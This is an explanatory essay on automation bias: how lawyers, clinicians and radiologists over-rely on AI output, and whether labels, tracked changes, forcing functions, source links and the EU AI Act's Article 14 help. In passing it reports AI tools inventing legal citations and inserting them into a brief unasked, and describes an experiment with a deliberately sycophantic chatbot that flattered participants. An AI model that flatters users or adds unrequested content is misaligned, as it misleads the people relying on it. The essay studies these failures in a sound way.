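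The lawyer said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, which his office had acquired in August 2025, and that this was the first appeal brief he had written with it in this way. Trust transfer should matter most when a tool is this new to its user. The judges seem to have had something similar in mind, because they warned that lawyers have a duty to understand a tool's faults even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers". But the lawyer didn't say he had trusted CoCounsel because of Westlaw, and he might have filed the same brief if any other AI tool had drafted it. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline.

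A Louisiana lawyer said, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that she had mistakenly verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, which she described as an AI-assisted research tool, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. If this is true, she checked her citations with a feature that could make the same kind of mistake she was checking for. The shared name would have made the two easy to confuse. However, she couldn't give the court the research history to prove her account, because the lawyer who had produced the citations was suspended from practice.

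The 2024 *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order* attributes a lawyer's errors to generative AI in his paid subscriptions, including Westlaw, Lexis and a Microsoft Word add-in.

### Drafted replies in medical records

Medical record systems offer better evidence than court cases because researchers can count the AI-drafted replies that clinicians reject as well as those they accept. In the United States, patients can write to their doctors through an online portal connected to the record system. Some systems now use a language model to draft a reply, which appears below the patient's message. The clinician can start from the draft or write a new reply.

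*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of these drafts. The table shows how often clinicians used them in three of the studies done in working clinics.

| Study | Users | Share of drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 119 nurses, medical assistants, physicians and other clinicians | 12% |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 clinicians | 20% |
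| Afshar and colleagues, first two phases | 27 physicians | 17.5% |
| Afshar and colleagues, follow-up | The same number of physicians, plus 17 nurses | 35.8% |

Users in these clinics did not accept AI-drafted replies uncritically. In Afshar and colleagues' study, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that clinicians in real clinics made little use of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

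Another study in Hu and colleagues' review, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, found that physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. They tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and change its substance, whereas complacent readers would be more likely to leave the substance unchanged.

These findings are reassuring, but they measure how much clinicians use drafts, not how many errors they catch. A doctor might reject one draft because it is too long or too sweet, then accept a shorter one with the wrong advice. Editing is also a weak sign of checking, since someone can shorten the greeting and add a sentence but leave a mistake in the middle.

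Low use could even be a sign of under-reliance, since none of these figures separates right drafts from wrong ones.

The rise in Afshar and colleagues' follow-up is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Clinicians may have come to trust the drafts more, or the nurses who joined may have received messages that were easier to answer. In English and colleagues' study, nurses were more likely than physicians to recommend the tool.

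Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. In the simulation, described in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, they gave drafts to 20 primary care physicians and planted errors in four of them. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

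That is far more than the 2.6% in Afshar and colleagues' clinics, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.6% is a share of all drafts, most of which clinicians never used. Biro and colleagues' physicians were answering simulated messages, and they could have been less careful than usual because no real patient would suffer if they were wrong. On the other hand, taking part in a study tends to make people more careful. With 20 physicians and four errors, the rates could easily be different in another group.

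The results are compatible if clinicians are good at rejecting obviously unsuitable drafts but poor at finding errors in drafts that read well. A low rate of use would then offer less protection than it seems to, because the drafts clinicians accept would be the ones that sound right.

How much harm this could do depends on how often real drafts are wrong. In a simulation with 100 invented cancer patients' messages, also covered by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The drafts came from GPT-4, an older model, so newer drafts are probably better. In a study of eye care, specialists judged between 54% and 90% of replies appropriate, depending on the specialty, so a doctor who had used drafts for only one kind of question would have a poor idea of how they performed on another.

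### Whether expertise helps

The lawyer with a 40-year career and the physicians who missed planted errors all knew enough to recognise a mistake. An experiment with radiologists measured how much such knowledge protects people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the experiment as giving the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among the studies it covers.

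Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
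|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still misread more than half of the mammograms.

The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, who might have scored somewhere in between if they had worked alone. A hospital would also be unlikely to accept an error rate of 12 in 40, although seeing errors that often gave people more chances to become suspicious. The opening run of ten correct answers probably had a large effect, as a good record did in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

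The suggestions were ratings on a scale, without any generated text. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident writing would make automation bias worse, but it identified no studies that tested this directly. Writing could also make errors easier to catch, since a paragraph gives an expert more to disagree with than a number does. That didn't help the Oregon lawyer, even though the paragraph he was reading named a case he knew.

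## What reduces over-reliance

Every remedy for over-reliance assumes a cause. If people trust an AI feature because they trust the product around it, a label that sets the feature apart should help. If they misunderstand what the feature does, as the Oregon lawyer did with Copilot, they need to see what it did. If checking takes too much effort, designers can make it easier or require people to stop and think before they accept an answer.

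### Labels and warnings

In Li and Aral's experiment on Google's summaries, telling people that AI had written a text made little difference to their trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger wording on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict in their life with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flattered them and agreed with them. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

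One group saw no label, and the other three each saw a different banner above the chat for the whole conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this harms relationships and well-being. The table shows how far each banner moved average answers from those of the unlabelled group, in standard deviations.

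| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's competence | Trust in its morals | Belief that one was in the right | Intention to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | No clear change | No clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus the harms | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The mildest banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because people talking to a chatbot already know that it is AI. The stronger banners lowered trust only slightly. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the largest shift, 0.18, means that about 57% of the people who saw that banner trusted the chatbot's morals less than the average person without a label did, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

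None of the changes in the last two columns is statistically reliable. The researchers conclude that warning labels change what people think of an AI system without reducing its influence on them, and may offer a false sense of protection.

The two effects are not so clearly different. The strongest banner reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, almost as much as it reduced their trust in the chatbot's competence, and given the margin of error, the reduction could be as large as 0.20. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful one. A useful increase in people's intention to make amends is less likely, because the strongest banner is unlikely to have raised it by more than 0.09.

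A warning might work better against a wrong number in a spreadsheet than against flattery, because someone who doubts the number can look it up. The researchers cite evidence that flattery influences people even when they recognise it as insincere. They leave open whether notices such as "may make mistakes" fail in the same way. They also point out that warnings from fact-checkers reduce belief in false content. But those warnings concern a particular claim, while a "may make mistakes" notice appears on right and wrong answers alike.

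A label that grades the product gives people more information. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people saw invented smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some had a traffic-light label showing how far they met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI: low, intermediate or high. People trusted products with better grades more, and were more willing to use them and pay extra for them. They rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the intermediate grade.

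*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), an earlier experiment with 102 people, used labels about data security and privacy and also found middling trust in unlabelled products. A middling rating is a sensible response to having no information, though Pfeuffer considers it unjustified for lack of that information. The brands were also new to everyone, so the ratings show what people assume about a product with no reputation. Under trust transfer theory, an unlabelled feature in a well-known word processor should get more than middling trust.

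Grades could help users trust an AI function less than the formulas beside it. The grades in the 2026 experiment had no effect on how people rated the brands, which suggests that a poor grade might not damage the whole product. But participants had seen each brand only once and had just learned what the colours meant, so they knew which products they were supposed to trust. They had no output to judge, so neither experiment shows whether grades help people catch more errors.

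Someone would also have to decide the grades, and Pfeuffer thinks objective criteria for doing so don't yet exist. One grade for a whole feature would hide which tasks it does well and which it does badly.

### Showing what the feature did

The Oregon lawyer might have avoided his mistake by using his word processor to compare his draft with Copilot's rewrite. Word processors have for years been able to mark every insertion and deletion between two versions of a document. The two cases would have appeared as new text in an argument he had written himself, and his colleague would also have seen from the marks that the brief had changed since the research.

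Marks like these make checking faster. Suppose one rewrite in 100 contains an invented citation, and a reader who looks for one finds it 80% of the time. By the earlier formula, spending 30 minutes rereading the whole brief is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 3,750 minutes (30 ÷ 0.008) of the reader's time, or about 62 hours. Spending 5 minutes checking only the marked insertions is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 625 minutes, or about 10 hours.

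The lawyer wasn't expecting new citations, though, so the marks would have helped him only if they had appeared without his asking.

They also become less useful when a tool rewrites nearly every sentence. Two citations among 400 small changes are easy to miss, much as Manzey and colleagues' participants missed the meaning of readings they had opened. Software could list any names, numbers, quotations and citations that are not in the original. An ordinary program can make this list by comparing the two texts, so it wouldn't depend on a language model that can make mistakes.

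Tracked changes can't help with a summary or a first draft, because all of the text is new. The nearest equivalent is to show the steps that led to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites a study of AI-assisted data analysis in which users were shown the task as a series of smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. This made them better at verifying the results and steering the analysis.

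People can also learn what a tool gets wrong by seeing it fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated control task. People who had experienced a few of the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. The benefit may be limited to the kinds of failure people have experienced, as in the earlier experiment with missed alarms, so training for an AI summariser should include omissions as well as invented facts.

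A tutorial could provide this experience quickly. By the earlier estimate, a user who checks one output in ten may find only one error in 100 uses. A tutorial with three wrong outputs, each explained afterwards, would show them as many errors as they would otherwise find in 300 uses, which is more than a year at five uses a week. It would also need to state the feature's real error rate, because someone who has just seen three failures in ten examples might expect the feature to be wrong 30% of the time and start to reject good output.

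### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also add a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist can interrupt a hasty judgement. The best-known test with AI is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021. *AI Watchdog* cites it as evidence that withholding information, or making people commit to a decision before they see the AI's recommendation, reduces automation bias more reliably than explaining the recommendation does. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

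Results since then have been mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not significantly improve their ability to tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones.

*AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on measuring over-reliance, list the same people as more likely to over-rely. If that pattern is general, forcing designs are least effective for the people most prone to over-reliance.

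The closest test to office software is in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI tool produced a step-by-step plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

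After reading the plan and the draft, some participants had to work out what the AI had assumed in choosing one of the steps. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge who had spotted the error.

In a simple comparison, people asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those asked what would happen if a step failed accepted the most. The difference between these two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither differed reliably from the people who only clicked "Proceed". None of the questions significantly increased how often people rejected sound plans or how demanding they found the tasks. People thought the "what if" question was more helpful than the assumptions question, so their opinions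 were a poor guide to which worked better.

The simple comparison treated each person's several answers as if they came from different people. A second analysis corrected for this and found the opposite. The odds of judging a plan correctly were 0.45 times as high for people asked about assumptions as for people who clicked "Proceed". The two analyses rank all four groups in exactly opposite orders, and the comparison between faulty and sound plans is also reversed. This would happen if the second analysis had mistakenly predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, the question about assumptions more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement, a stronger result than Ghosh and colleagues claim. If not, the question did harm. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak support for their conclusion that the question reduces over-reliance.

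### What the extra thinking costs

Slowing people down may make them warier of everything the AI produces. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. This is a correlation, and people may take longer over questions that make them doubt any advice. Raising the stakes had no reliable effect on how well people used the advice, and the trend was towards accepting more wrong advice. This is surprising because, in the checking formula, a larger loss always makes a check more worthwhile.

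When a feature is usually right, general wariness makes users reject many good suggestions. In the earlier example, the feature made 200 suggestions, 180 right and 20 wrong. Suppose a compulsory pause makes the user reject an extra 10% of both kinds. They will avoid 2 more errors but lose 18 more good suggestions. The pause is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than nine times as much damage as losing a good suggestion.

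Deciding first also takes time, even if it doesn't make people warier. Suppose a feature makes 200 suggestions, one in ten of them wrong, and the user spends 5 minutes forming their own view before seeing each one. That takes 1,000 minutes. If it cuts the number of errors they accept from 15 to 10, they spend 200 minutes per error avoided. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, the same routine would take about 2,000 minutes per error avoided. Requiring users to decide first therefore becomes harder to justify as AI features improve, even though the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

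Many embedded features would be pointless if people had to do the whole task before seeing the AI's output. Someone who has already summarised a report doesn't need the AI's summary. A smaller commitment may be practical. For example, a doctor could choose between "yes", "no" and "come in for an appointment" before seeing a drafted reply to a patient. This would take a few seconds and give the doctor something to compare with the draft. Another way to save time is to interrupt people only when they seem too trusting, as Srinivasan and Thomason did.

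### Making checks cheaper

Explanations are the most common attempt to help people check AI output, and they often fail. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that they can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. The same paper describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. This fits the view that people consider how much effort a check takes. An explanation as long as the problem gives them more to read without making the answer quicker to check.

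Showing people only part of a solution and leaving them to finish it makes them engage with the problem. In another experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, this reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation. Showing the complete solution reduced it more, perhaps because people had more places to notice a mistake.

The quickest way to check a summary would be to follow a link from each sentence to the passage it came from. In the earlier example, checking the summary of a 40-page report meant spending 80 minutes reading the report, which was worthwhile only if a mistake would lose the user more than about 33 hours. If the summary makes 13 claims and each linked passage takes 20 seconds to read, the check takes a little over 4 minutes. With the same 5% error rate and the same chance of finding an error, it is worthwhile if a mistake would lose the user more than about 108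 minutes.

These links wouldn't expose an omission, because a missing fact has no sentence to click. They might also make people trust answers more even if they seldom check the links, as references did in Li and Aral's experiment. Showing the linked passage beside the sentence, without a click, might avoid this second problem.

Another option is for the model to flag uncertain answers, so that people can check only those. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recommend this, but they note that training tends to favour confident language and that a language model's uncertainty is still hard to compute reliably. Unreliable flags would waste people's time on correct answers and reassure them about wrong ones.

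### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it.

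Awareness is a modest requirement, given how poorly warnings and instructions work. The article goes further for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, although European or national law can waive this check for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

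Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments dated 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives medical devices as an example of such products. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

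Most AI features in office software and search engines probably fall outside Article 14. INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial summary of the list of sensitive uses, names eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and justice. Writing an email or looking up a recipe isn't among them. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the Act also exempts systems within these areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve the result of work a person has already completed.

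The Act's example of this exemption, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is a tool that improves the language of documents people have already drafted, for instance by making the tone more professional. This example depends on the same assumption the Oregon lawyer made, that an editing tool will only edit the text.

Some features in medical record systems may be covered, since healthcare appears on INNOQ's list and medical devices are regulated products. But under the July amendments, AI intended only for user assistance or convenience doesn't count as a safety component of a regulated product. The makers of a tool that drafts replies to patients could argue that this exclusion applies to it.

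For the systems that Article 14 does cover, responsibility for automation bias falls mainly on the provider. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. Even a clerk who is fully aware of the bias can over-rely on a system if the employer allows only 30 seconds per decision, and the provider has little control over that time limit.

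The Act's rule on AI literacy applies much more widely, covering all providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them, including an ordinary office with an AI writing tool. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but under the July amendments they need only take measures to support its development. A short course may not achieve much by itself. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a brief lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.
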